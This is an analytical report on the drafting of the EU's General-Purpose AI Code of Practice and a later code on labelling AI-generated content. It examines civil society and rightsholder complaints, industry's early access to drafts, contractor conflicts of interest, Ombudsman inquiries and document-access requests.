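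The European Writers' Council also complained privately to Virkkunen, calling the "rushed procedure" "highly inappropriate", according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which saw the complaint. The description fits the first round better than the third, which allowed more working days for comment, though the third draft had arrived late and unannounced.

Other rightsholders' bodies focused on the code's text. In a joint statement, major European copyright associations said they could not support a code that undermined the AI Act's objectives and contravened EU law (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

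The legislators' letter of 25 March also concerned the code's content. De La Feld lists the signatories as Brando Benifei, the negotiators for four political groups in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Spanish presidency of the Council. They told Virkkunen that they had never meant to let companies choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code to reinterpret a law that legislators had already agreed on. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they urged Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks.

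Benifei had also signed the July 2024 letter, in which MEPs warned that dominant companies might influence the drafting "in an isolated way" and that the result would be narrow. The passages of the new letter quoted in the press do not mention workshops or consultation, though the letter could be read as a claim that what the MEPs warned of had happened. The negotiators objected to the chairs exceeding their authority, which would apply even if every participant had had the same access and a majority had wanted the change.

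Sixteen organisations and individual experts signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), another letter to Virkkunen. They included the children's rights group 5Rights, Article 19, CDT Europe and the European Writers' Council. They wanted the chairs to put risks to fundamental rights back on the mandatory list, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They credited the process with "many gains", and their only criticism of it was a fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

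The signatories may have been unhappy with the workshops and deadlines even though they did not write about them. People from Article 19 and the European Writers' Council criticised the procedure when the campaign groups interviewed them. By late March the consultation was nearly over but the text could still change, so it made sense to write about the text.

The sixteen signatories also pointed to a way companies could influence the Code without attending meetings. On a website explaining the draft, the chairs had written that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible", with a safety framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited there seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If they were right, gaps in companies'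 safety policies could carry over into the Code, and companies that had published such policies early had helped define normal practice, an advantage that giving every group the same number of workshops would not have removed.

The technology industry was also dissatisfied. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction" and found its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The associations thought the text was improving and wanted further changes in the same direction, whereas the authors and civil society groups thought it was getting worse. This suggests that the third draft had moved towards industry on the issues these groups cared about most. The chairs therefore could not infer from complaints on both sides that they had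 struck a fair balance.

### The workshop for civil society

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. The chairs had first met the model providers in October 2024, almost twenty weeks before that draft came out.

On 11 March, the European Commission announced that it would offer dedicated workshops to model providers and member states' representatives, and that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society organisations and downstream industry to additional ones. It presented the additional workshops as a further refinement of the consultation and did not mention that anyone had been asking for them. Downstream companies were thus in the same position as civil society, although they are businesses like the model providers and depend directly on what those providers tell them.

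The Commission gave no date or guest list for the civil society workshop. It must have taken place by 30 April, when the campaign groups published an interview in which Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 spoke of it in the past tense. She described what the organisers "told us", so someone from Article 19 was probably there, but she did not name the other participants. It is unclear whether the chairs invited authors and other rightsholders. The AI Office had put them under the same admission rules as civil society in 2024, but the workshop announcement did not mention them.

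According to van der Geest, the organisers told participants that "there would only be minor changes possible". She concluded that they saw civil society's input as "secondary at best". The organisers had reason to limit expectations. The chairs had already gone through two rounds of comments, the law required a code by 2 May, and the Commission had announced that this was the last round for everybody. Reopening the main choices would have delayed the text further, and promising large changes might have misled participants.

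That defence does not explain why the workshop came so late. The providers attended their first workshop before there was a draft, when a good argument could still affect its structure. By the end of March they were on their fourth round, so they had had several chances to raise again any point the chairs had not accepted. Even an equally long and frank workshop with the same chairs would have been worth less to civil society at this stage.

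The prediction of minor changes also proved too cautious. In the final Code, the chairs required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for systemic risks, and dropped the measure on copyright in other people's datasets. Van der Geest may have remembered a more careful statement, or the organisers may have changed their minds later. Either way, participants who believed what they heard had reason to ask only for small corrections when larger changes were still possible.

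Civil society may have influenced the change on fundamental rights through the workshop, but the chairs had also received written comments on the subject, and the legislators and the sixteen signatories had protested to Virkkunen.

### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press freedom organisation, left the process on 2 April. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, RSF said it left because the draft did not protect people's access to reliable information and because technology companies had an "overwhelming influence" on the drafting. It was especially worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that RSF had "not been heard" and, in French, that it would not play the useful idiot. He also said that the Code did not contain "a single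 concrete provision" against AI's proven dangers to reliable information.

RSF's statement criticises both the draft and the drafting process. Bruttin's evidence, at least as quoted, concerns only what the draft left out. That is a serious objection for an organisation that had joined to defend access to information. But it supports the charge of excessive industry influence only if the chairs left out those safeguards because companies opposed them, and the quoted statements do not show that they did.

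RSF left three days after written comments on the third draft had closed, when the last scheduled working groups and the March plenary were also over. It therefore gave up little of its remaining formal influence, apart from the closing plenary and perhaps the civil society workshop, and gained publicity for its criticism. It would have given up much more by leaving in November.

Corporate Europe Observatory writes that "some" civil society organisations walked out, but it names only RSF. Others stayed because they feared that the Code would become weaker without them. An anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it", but also saw a real risk "that the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there".

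Both fears were reasonable. The AI Office could point to the number and variety of participants as a sign of quality, whether or not the chairs had accepted their arguments. But an organisation that left could no longer correct a misleading claim in a meeting or notice when a protection disappeared from the text. It would also have relied on others to stay. If all the children's rights groups had left, for example, the chairs would have heard less about child safety.

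The two risks also depended on what other organisations did. The AI Office could easily carry on after one departure, but fifty might have made the Code look like an agreement between companies and the Commission. A joint walk-out needed organising, however, and participants did not have a full list of who was taking part. They also disagreed about how much they could still gain. A group working on dangerous model capabilities, whose main risks were still mandatory to assess, had less reason to leave than RSF.

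Model providers did not face this dilemma, because they could take part until the end, win concessions and still decline to sign the code. Civil society organisations' only leverage was to leave the process or withhold their approval.

The three authors' federations stayed in the drafting process but tried to withhold their approval. In their March letter, they said that unless the text improved very substantially, the AI Office should not claim that the outcome reflected their concerns, or use their involvement "to help render legitimacy" to it. This let them keep arguing for changes while recording their dissent. But the AI Office did not have to attach that dissent to the Code. When the Commission published the final text in July, it referred to the input of more than a thousand stakeholders, a figure that does not show how many of them objected to the result.

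### The objection that the process had no rules

The legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the procedure for a different reason in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 8 April 2025). Civil society groups wanted the kind of access that the providers had, while Ebers thought the AI Office had gone from planning to draft the Code behind closed doors to creating an unwieldy process with too many participants. He thought that nearly 1,000 stakeholders and a very short timetable left little room for careful deliberation.

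Ebers compares the Code to harmonised standards. A separate regulation governs how the standards bodies draw up these standards, and the European Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. Ebers argues that the Code would have a comparable effect and that the court would probably treat it the same way, so the drafting had to respect the rule of law in procedure as well as content. Yet the drafters had only Article 56, which Ebers says left them with "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards".

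Part of this argument rests on a doubtful reading of the Act. Ebers writes that companies following the Code would get a presumption of conformity once the Commission adopted it through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. Articles 53 and 55 reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, and the authorities could also judge a code adequate without an implementing act. But Ebers adds that the Code would in practice shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced the law. That influence is enough to justify asking for a proper procedure, even if the Code does not have the legal status of a standard.

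Ebers also exaggerates the lack of political involvement by describing the drafting, in the Verfassungsblog article, as having no input from the European Parliament and no oversight by member states. The chairs had presented their work to Parliament, and governments followed the process through the AI Board. These contacts gave neither institution a vote on the wording, however, and Ebers is right that no law specified how much say they should have.

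On substance, Ebers wanted nearly the opposite of the civil society groups. Ebers argued that the third draft went beyond the Act by requiring outside assessments before release and by asking developers to check how others had collected copyrighted data. The legislators who wrote to Virkkunen thought it fell short of the Act on fundamental rights. Both accused the drafters of using the code to rewrite the Act, and both could be right, since a code can add duties in one chapter and remove them in another.

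Fixed rules would have helped with several of the practical complaints. They could have set a minimum time for comments, required reasons for rejecting the main objections, and settled who received minutes and when. They would also have made broken promises easier to spot. But they would not necessarily have given civil society more influence, because the people writing them would still have had to decide who got a seat. The standards committees that Ebers takes as a model have established procedures, yet industry experts fill most of their seats.

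### The complaint about the contractors

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl turned to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. They said the Commission had not answered follow-up questions from their investigation, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The complaint, which they planned to file on 4 June, concerned the contractors that supported the AI Office, particularly the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera.

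The two groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera stood to gain from the rules on general-purpose AI. Wavestone helped companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Kroet reports that Intellera's owner, Accenture, earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The third contractor, CEPS, offered its corporate members, including the large technology companies, "input on CEPS research priorities".

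An earlier press report had said that none of Wavestone's clients provided general-purpose models. This could be literally true even though Microsoft had chosen the firm as a partner, because French companies may have paid for the work. But a consultancy that makes money by installing a developer's product has an interest in that product's success, even if the developer is not its client.

The campaigners relied on the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how the institutions spend money. It requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interest "can affect or risk" its capacity to do the work independently, impartially and objectively. The tender specifications also ruled out conflicting interests that might harm performance of the contract, and the Commission had asked bidders to say whether they had any.

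In their complaint, the two groups wrote that the Commission should reject a consultancy with "a vested commercial interest". This is stronger than the regulation, which also requires the interest to create a risk for the particular job. Booking speakers for a meeting leaves little room for bias, but summarising hundreds of disputed comments leaves a lot. Because the rule covers risks, the campaigners did not have to show that a contractor had distorted anything. But they did need to know what the contractors did, and Wavestone had refused to tell them.

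Christoph Demmke, the professor who had cautioned the campaigners that such ties alone do not make a conflict of interest, also told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked independently for a conflict.

The Commission does not seem to have answered these questions publicly. Euronews reported on 30 April that a Commission spokesperson had denied "structural favouring", but the denial was about participants' access to the drafting, not about the contractors.

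The campaigners also cited a 2020 warning from the Ombudsman about giving policy contracts to firms with an interest in the market concerned. The warning almost certainly came from the case of the investment company BlackRock. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case* reports that the Ombudsman thought the Commission should have asked more questions about the company's motives, pricing and safeguards. But she did not find maladministration. She blamed the rules, which she considered too vague to help officials recognise conflicts beyond a narrow range of employment ties.

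The precedent supported the campaigners' view that the Commission should examine bidders' commercial interests closely, but it showed that a contract could look questionable without breaking the existing rules. In a later case about a competition consultancy, the European Ombudsman welcomed changes the Commission had made, including an update to its internal guidance on professional conflicts of interest, and promised to keep monitoring the matter.

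The outcome of the complaint about the AI contractors is unclear. In spring 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries about AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They concerned the development of AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. None was about the contractors. Anjinho may have declined to open an inquiry, already closed one, or classed the complaint as a procurement matter.

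A complaint from a different person, a member of the European Parliament, led to the inquiry into gaps between the Act and the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports the MEP's objection that the Code seemed to excuse providers from keeping some of the energy data the Act requires. Anjinho closed that inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on such data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

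Even a quick decision on the contractors would probably have come too late to affect the drafting, because the Commission published the Code 36 days after the planned filing date. The Ombudsman can also only recommend changes, not cancel a contract. An inquiry could still have established which comments the contractors summarised and whether anyone had checked their work.

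## The final text and who saw it first, May to August 2025

The AI Act's deadline of 2 May passed without a code. Euronews reported that the Commission would not say that week whether it would meet the deadline, although it had already written in a separate consultation that it expected to publish the Code in May or June. Soon several sources said only "before August". Stieffatre reported in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* that the Commission had not given stakeholders an exact date.

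The law firm Slaughter and May attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of making both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with the copyright rules. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, partly blame mounting criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. They write that the chairs and the AI Office spent the two months before publication trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible". Uuk is not a neutral observer, since he took part in the process for the Future of Life Institute, but he and Caroli also call it understandable that the drafters listened to companies that would have to apply the rules.

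As planned, there were only three rounds of comment, and no fourth draft went out. But the AI Office had not announced that model providers would see a further version while everyone else waited.

### Industry asks for a simpler text

In May, ten business associations, including CCIA, DOT Europe and Allied for Startups, published a joint statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. They said they represented companies from model developers to the businesses that use AI systems. They wanted the final draft to be "significantly simpler, less prescriptive". Their examples of excessive rules included compulsory outside involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting and some of the copyright measures. They also thought the effect on downstream providers was unclear.

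The associations warned that without changes the Code would deter companies from taking part, but they did not complain about access. They asked "EU policymakers" to make "deliberate policy choices" across the text. Formally, those choices belonged to the 13 independent chairs, but the associations evidently thought the Commission could settle them, or at least that it was worth asking.

Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI similarly asked for a Code "as simple as possible" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*). An EU official told Euronews in May that US companies had been "very proactive" but seemed to be pulling back because of the change of government in Washington, so the Commission had reason to court them.

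### Who received which text

The sequence below comes from press reports, participants and a law firm's slides, because the Commission did not publish a record of it.

| Date in 2025 | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 June | Leading model providers | Bilateral talks, but nothing on copyright |
| By 24 June | Model providers | A revised draft of the rules on systemic risk |
| 30 June | AI Board | A meeting; unclear whether members had the full text |
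| 2 July | Model providers | A workshop on the final Code |
| 3 July | All participants | An overview at the closing plenary |
| 10 July | The public | The final text |

The accusation of favouritism came from Paul Nemitz, who had just retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. On 30 June, they wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They did not name the companies or a source.

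There is good evidence that the meetings took place. On 10 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that bilateral discussions were under way to secure leading companies' support. *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*, a notice from the academic publishers' trade association STM, also describes the AI Office as engaging bilaterally with providers. STM and other rightsholders' organisations were urging the Commission to be more transparent.

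The claim about the text is partly right. Two weeks later, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies developing general-purpose models had received a streamlined draft on systemic risk. The draft broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes, kept outside evaluators, and set conditions for using internal teams. The final Code also covers fundamental rights and outside evaluation, so Bertuzzi clearly had good information about a real draft.

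In a July letter, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and three other MEPs asked how the Commission could have safeguarded due process. They wrote that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" (quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

These sources are less independent than they look. STM refers to "latest reports", and its wording resembles Bertuzzi's article of 10 June. The MEPs wrote "reportedly", so they too were relying on someone else's account. Much of the evidence may therefore come from one well-informed journalist.

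None of the other sources says that only American companies received the draft. Bertuzzi refers broadly to developers of general-purpose models, and the MEPs to "most providers", which could include European ones such as Mistral AI. The companies also didn't have the full text from the start. On 10 June they were still "in the dark" about copyright, and the draft Bertuzzi described two weeks later concerned systemic risk. If the MEPs were right about the full text, the providers must have received the rest just before that report or after it.

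National governments had at least a chance to discuss the Code before publication. STM expected the AI Office to consult the AI Board during June, and *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*, Frank's (2025) presentation for the law firm Taylor Wessing, includes a timeline with a Board meeting on 30 June. Neither source shows whether the governments had the full text at that stage. There is no comparable report that civil society organisations or rightsholders received a draft in June.

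Early access to the draft made a practical difference. In the week of the July workshops, CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* still attacked the March draft for making the assessment of fundamental rights optional. The chairs had already replaced that draft, and the providers had held a version with wider risk categories for at least a week. With the same access, CAIDP might still have found the new rules too weak, but it could have spent the last days of its campaign arguing about their actual wording.

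The AI Office had a reasonable case for showing providers a finished text. Article 56(9) requires it to take the necessary steps to have a code ready, including inviting providers to adhere, and a sensible company has its lawyers read a document before committing to it. The legal duties also began only 23 days after publication. But this does not explain why the AI Office could not have sent the same draft for information to the other participants, who had received three earlier drafts without difficulty, with a note that the comment period was over.

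The Commission does not seem to have answered the claim directly. Its spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" at the end of April, two months before Nemitz and Oueslati wrote.

### The letter to von der Leyen

On 25 June, more than 40 academics, other experts and civil society organisations, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that they urged the Commission to resist industry lobbying that would dilute the Code, and argued that weaker rules would shift the compliance burden from the large developers to smaller companies. ALLAI, whose president signed the letter, describes its target in *Open Letter* as people attacking the Code "at the last minute".

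The published summaries include no complaint about meetings or early drafts, although MLex had reported on the providers' new draft the day before. In defending the Code, the signatories cited input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Three months earlier, the authors' federations had asked the AI Office not to use their participation this way. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the broad consultation was valuable and that the Commission would waste it by giving a few companies the last word.

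### The workshop and the closing plenary

Press reports before the event described a workshop on 2 and 3 July to win companies over. Frank's timeline lists a provider workshop on 2 July and a joint closing event on 3 July. An internal document seen by Euronews listed the final Code and the "benefits of signing the Code" as discussion topics. The earlier provider workshops had tested whether the measures were feasible, but this one was at least partly meant to persuade companies to sign.

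Caroli and Uuk write that participants in the promised closing plenary on 3 July, including model providers, saw "an overview of the final text". The AI Office had originally planned for companies to announce at the plenary whether they would use the Code, but neither Caroli and Uuk nor COMMUNIA, which also described the session, mentions any company doing so.

Before the event, CADE and CAIDP both wrote that it would present copyright provisions that had not been circulated during the nine months of drafting. But all three drafts contained copyright measures that anyone could read, so the two groups presumably meant the revised provisions, which the AI Office had held back even from the companies in early June.

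Participants do not seem to have seen finished wording on copyright at the plenary either. Frank's slides, dated 8 July and apparently from the closing event, list the main feedback "addressed and what we preserved". The lists are specific about transparency: companies no longer had to use the standard documentation form if they recorded the information elsewhere. The entries on copyright are much vaguer. They include a commitment to "strengthen certain commitments", without specifying which, and describe the measures on other people's datasets as "to be re-considered".

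COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a matching account. At the last plenary session, the copyright chair said that the drafters might drop the dataset checks because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. The chair also had doubts about the measure on memorisation, a technical term with no legal definition. A week later both measures were gone, though a broader commitment to prevent infringing output replaced the one on memorisation.

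The chair's explanation shows why an overview was a poor substitute for a draft. A developer might criticise the dataset checks as too expensive, while a publisher might criticise them for catching too little. Deleting the checks would satisfy the developer but leave the publisher worse off. Participants who heard about the idea on 3 July had no further round of written comments in which to object.

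The text kept changing until the end. On publication day, Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* that some final changes had made it into the Code, "with mixed results" on copyright. The companies' early view of the text evidently did not let them dictate it, since not all of the late changes favoured them. COMMUNIA found that the chairs had strengthened the commitment to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt, as it and rightsholders had asked. CCIA complained that the rules on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse. But the MEPs objected to last-minute cuts in public transparency and to weaker rules on assessing and reducing risks.

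### Publication

When the Commission published the Code on 10 July, Commissioner Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". "Co-designed" overstates the role of most participants, who could only comment.

CCIA's Boniface de Champris said that companies were "left in the dark" with so little time before 2 August. The Commission had yet to publish its guidelines and the template for summarising training data, so nobody could fully judge what signing would involve. The complaint is strongest for small developers that had no bilateral meetings, since companies that had been reading drafts since June were better prepared, even without the guidelines and template.

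Benifei criticised the procedure but supported the result. He said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that since providers had "obtained important concessions", they had no excuse not to uphold the Code. On 16 July he and Michael McNamara, who had also signed the MEPs' letter, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). The two views were consistent, but the endorsement also meant that the Commission suffered little political damage for leaving Parliament out of the last stage.

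### The Commission's opinion and its critics

On 1 August, a day before the duties took effect, the Commission issued its formal opinion on the Code. It found the text adequate under Article 56(6) and noted that the AI Board would make a separate assessment, as Digital Policy Alert records. The Commission also had to consider Article 56(4), under which codes should take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties.

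The Commission concluded that the Code did so. According to MediaLaws, the Commission found the documentation duties proportionate to a provider's size and role. It also found that the copyright measures considered both what was feasible for providers and how to protect rightsholders, and that the rules on systemic risk required companies to consider downstream systems and the people who use them, including vulnerable groups.

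All of these reasons concern the content of the Code. MediaLaws objects that the opinion "largely sidesteps" problems with the drafting process, and argues that an opaque and unequal process is unlikely to produce rules that earn lasting trust. Paragraph 4 prescribes no procedure, so the Commission was on fairly safe legal ground. Still, an official reading a copyright measure can see that it mentions both sides but cannot tell how well the drafters understood each of them. The Commission also had little incentive to discuss the process, because its own AI Office had designed it.

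MediaLaws makes a good point about people whom the dispute between companies and campaigners tends to leave out, such as single mothers and disabled people who could not spend whole working days on drafts. Its concern that some chairs were not EU citizens is weaker, since a chair's nationality does not show that they served a foreign interest. It also objects that working group members had no part in the writing, but 300 people can hardly write a legal text together. For future revisions, it proposes open drafting, equal access, workable timetables and safeguards to stop any one group from dominating.

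Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more favourable. The London think tank reports that some in civil society accused the drafters of privileging US companies, while others praised the inclusive process but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. These barriers applied even where access was formally equal, since a children's charity could open the same draft as Google and still have nobody able to judge a rule on model evaluation. Chatham House calls the process "transparent, inclusive" and sees both good practice and cautionary tales in it. The plenary can fairly be called inclusive, but it is hard to call the process transparent when participants had no workshop minutes and the companies read the last drafts before anyone else.

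Chatham House also wanted the AI Office and the chairs to support a public report on how they had designed the process. It suggested that the report cover how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings should be open or closed, and how regulators should deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies.

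## What was disclosed and what changed afterwards, August 2025 to December 2026

### One researcher's request

The AI Office had promised participants minutes of the provider workshops, and some participants had also asked for a full list of names. In April 2025, with the drafting nearly over, they reportedly had neither. In December 2025, Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying public participation in EU policymaking, sought such information by filing a request under the EU regulation on public access to documents.

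Carvalho wanted to know which civil society groups had taken part and what they had contributed. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, he asked for the names of the academics and experts who had commented, and for lists of participants in each round. He also asked for the AI Office's presentation on how it had selected applicants, the results of its surveys, and the July 2024 consultation responses on systemic risk. He requested documents describing the work of the contractors Intellera and Wavestone, and offered to accept them with everything but the tasks blacked out.

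The Commission had 15 working days to answer. On the last of them, 8 January 2026, it gave itself another 15 because it needed to consult other departments. It missed the new deadline too, writing that day that a reply was "about to come". On 10 February, eight working days late, it replied with a proposal, asking Carvalho to explain the purpose of the request and to narrow it to 15 documents.

Carvalho answered that no EU legislation or case law sets such a limit, and that the Commission had released far more than 15 documents in response to earlier requests. He still asked for nearly a thousand feedback forms, though he was willing to leave out comments on transparency and copyright and to wait longer for the rest.

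A limit of 15 documents would have covered almost everything in the request about how the AI Office ran the process. By Carvalho's count, the participant lists, workshop minutes, presentation on selection and contractors' papers came to about 16 documents. The other half of the request concerned the comment forms, and a handful of those would have been too few to show a pattern. Checking each long form for personal data and business secrets was a practical difficulty for the Commission, but it could have avoided much of this work by asking respondents at the outset whether it could publish their answers.

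Carvalho's original request was only for documents showing who had taken part in the workshops, and the Commission's list of its holdings includes the workshop minutes under that heading. The minutes may therefore record which companies attended, whereas the list that campaigners obtained in 2025 showed only which companies the AI Office had invited. The contractors' papers on the Commission's list include reports on the "progress of the chapters", a title that suggests the contractors followed the drafting as well as the logistics.

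The Commission later sent Carvalho three more replies, with six, two and nine attachments. The covering messages do not describe the attachments, so it is unclear whether they include the minutes. The 17 attachments may not correspond to the 16 documents on the running of the process, because some are probably letters and a single file can hold hundreds of forms. If they do include the minutes, the Commission released them to one researcher more than 15 months after the first workshop, too late for anyone to use them to comment on a draft.

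### What the signatories discuss among themselves

In the law article *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) treat the drafting process as an example of the AI Act's reliance on industry to regulate itself. They also mention the concerns about privileged access for US providers near the end of the drafting. Their source is a June 2025 article that Amin Oueslati co-wrote with Paul Nemitz, and they add no new evidence.

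Gardhouse and colleagues explain why access still matters now that the Code is finished. The Code seldom prescribes a particular test or safeguard. Companies choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the state of the art, and then justify the choice. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, the Code lists possible safeguards such as incident monitoring but does not require them. Anyone who can discuss with the AI Office what counts as appropriate can therefore still influence what the rules mean in practice.

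The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a forum where signatories can hold such discussions, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The same page lists 21 signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24, which may be because the Commission keeps updating its list. Apple, Meta and Hugging Face are not on it, although all three reportedly received invitations to the provider workshops, where they could have argued for changes to the text.

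The taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use of models could help companies find risks after release. It also discussed "marginal-risk clauses" in companies' safety frameworks, under which a company might change its approach to safety because competitors were releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

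The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members, so the taskforce is more open than the provider workshops were in that respect. Regulators normally meet the companies they supervise, but neither the Commission's page nor CADE's report mentions a seat for civil society, downstream providers or rightsholders. Every company on the taskforce has some interest in keeping the option of marginal-risk clauses, so all the opposition has to come from the AI Office.

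The case for hearing from outsiders is even clearer on copyright. At the July meeting, the taskforce discussed what companies must disclose about their web crawlers and how the crawlers respect opt-outs such as robots.txt. Signatories must also offer to notify rightsholders automatically when this information changes. A picture agency or a writers' federation would know whether the notifications arrive and whether its members can understand them. The taskforce could hear from such groups for half an hour without giving them a permanent seat.

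### A second code, drafted in mixed company

Eight weeks after the Commission published the Code, the AI Office had a chance to run the drafting differently. On 4 September 2025 it invited applications to help draft another code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content ("the labelling code"). This code concerns Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Article 50 also requires deployers, the businesses and other bodies that use such systems, to disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

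The process again had a consultation, an opening plenary, working groups and independent experts who wrote the drafts, but the details differed considerably.

| | General-Purpose AI Code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Time to apply | 26 days, mostly in August | 35 days, in September and October |
| Working groups and drafters | 4 groups, 13 experts | 2 groups, 6 experts |
| Workshops before the first draft | One, for model providers only | Three, for companies, civil society and academics together |
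| Separate workshops for companies | In every round | None announced |
| Days to comment on each draft | 14, 27 and 19 | 37 and 25 |
| Full working days in that time | 9, 11 and 13 | 19 and 16 |
| Minutes | Promised to participants, who reportedly had not received them by April 2025 | Published for the workshops of November 2025 |
| List of participants | Organisations only | Published for the workshops of November 2025 |
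| Time between the final text and the start of the duties | 23 days | 53 days |
| Complaints | About access, deadlines and secrecy as well as the text | About the tight schedule and the text |

The working days for both codes assume the same Christmas closure.

The AI Office was inconsistent about the role each group would have. In the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), it invited companies, civil society organisations and academics alike to take part in the "drawing-up", the stronger of the two roles in Article 56. But in the Commission's accompanying *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, the Office kept the old distinction, calling providers and deployers the "main addressees" and inviting the others to "support the drafting process".

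It seems to have had less effect on who met the drafters. According to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), the workshops of 17 and 18 November 2025 brought together developers of generative AI, makers of detection tools, industry associations, civil society, international organisations and researchers. They discussed feasibility, the subject that had justified separate provider workshops a year earlier. If a company called a watermark impracticable, someone who built watermarks could now respond. The drafters had not yet written anything, so all participants could try to influence the structure of the text.

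The call also treated business deployers somewhat as the AI Office had treated rightsholders in 2024. It invited associations of deployers, while the earlier call had let a software company apply in its own name. Inviting associations makes sense for a duty that can apply to any firm that publishes a deepfake, but it meant that some affected businesses had to rely on a trade association.

The AI Office also gave participants more time for each draft. The total comment period only rose from 60 days to 62, but participants had two drafts to read instead of three, on a much narrower subject. The comment period on the first draft ran over the holidays again, from 17 December to 23 January, but left three full weeks afterwards.

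The schedule for the code on AI-generated content was still short. In *GenAI developers face tight schedule for EU content-labeling code of practice* (October 2025), Bertuzzi noted that it would leave little time between the final version and the Act's August deadline. The drafters, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, acknowledged in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) that the text was still broad partly because there had been "insufficient time" to work out detailed proposals for every issue. Participants commenting on a vague draft have to guess what they are agreeing to, and extra days do not help much.

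The participation figures are again confusing. The AI Office gives "over 187 participants" in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. But the drafters counted 187 written submissions to the initial consultation and separately mentioned hundreds of participants. The Office has probably mistaken the number of submissions for the number of participants.

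### Did the AI Office learn from the criticism?

The improvements match the complaints of 2025 closely enough to suggest that criticism prompted them. Publishing minutes and names took little effort and answered two of the most specific objections. But the Commission did not present any of these changes as a response to criticism in its announcements, and there is another explanation for the mixed workshops. Only a few dozen companies develop general-purpose models, and they can meet in one room. The labelling code is addressed to every provider of a generative system and to deployers of all kinds, from broadcasters to advertising agencies. No small group of companies could speak for all of them, and the result depended less on any single company's cooperation.

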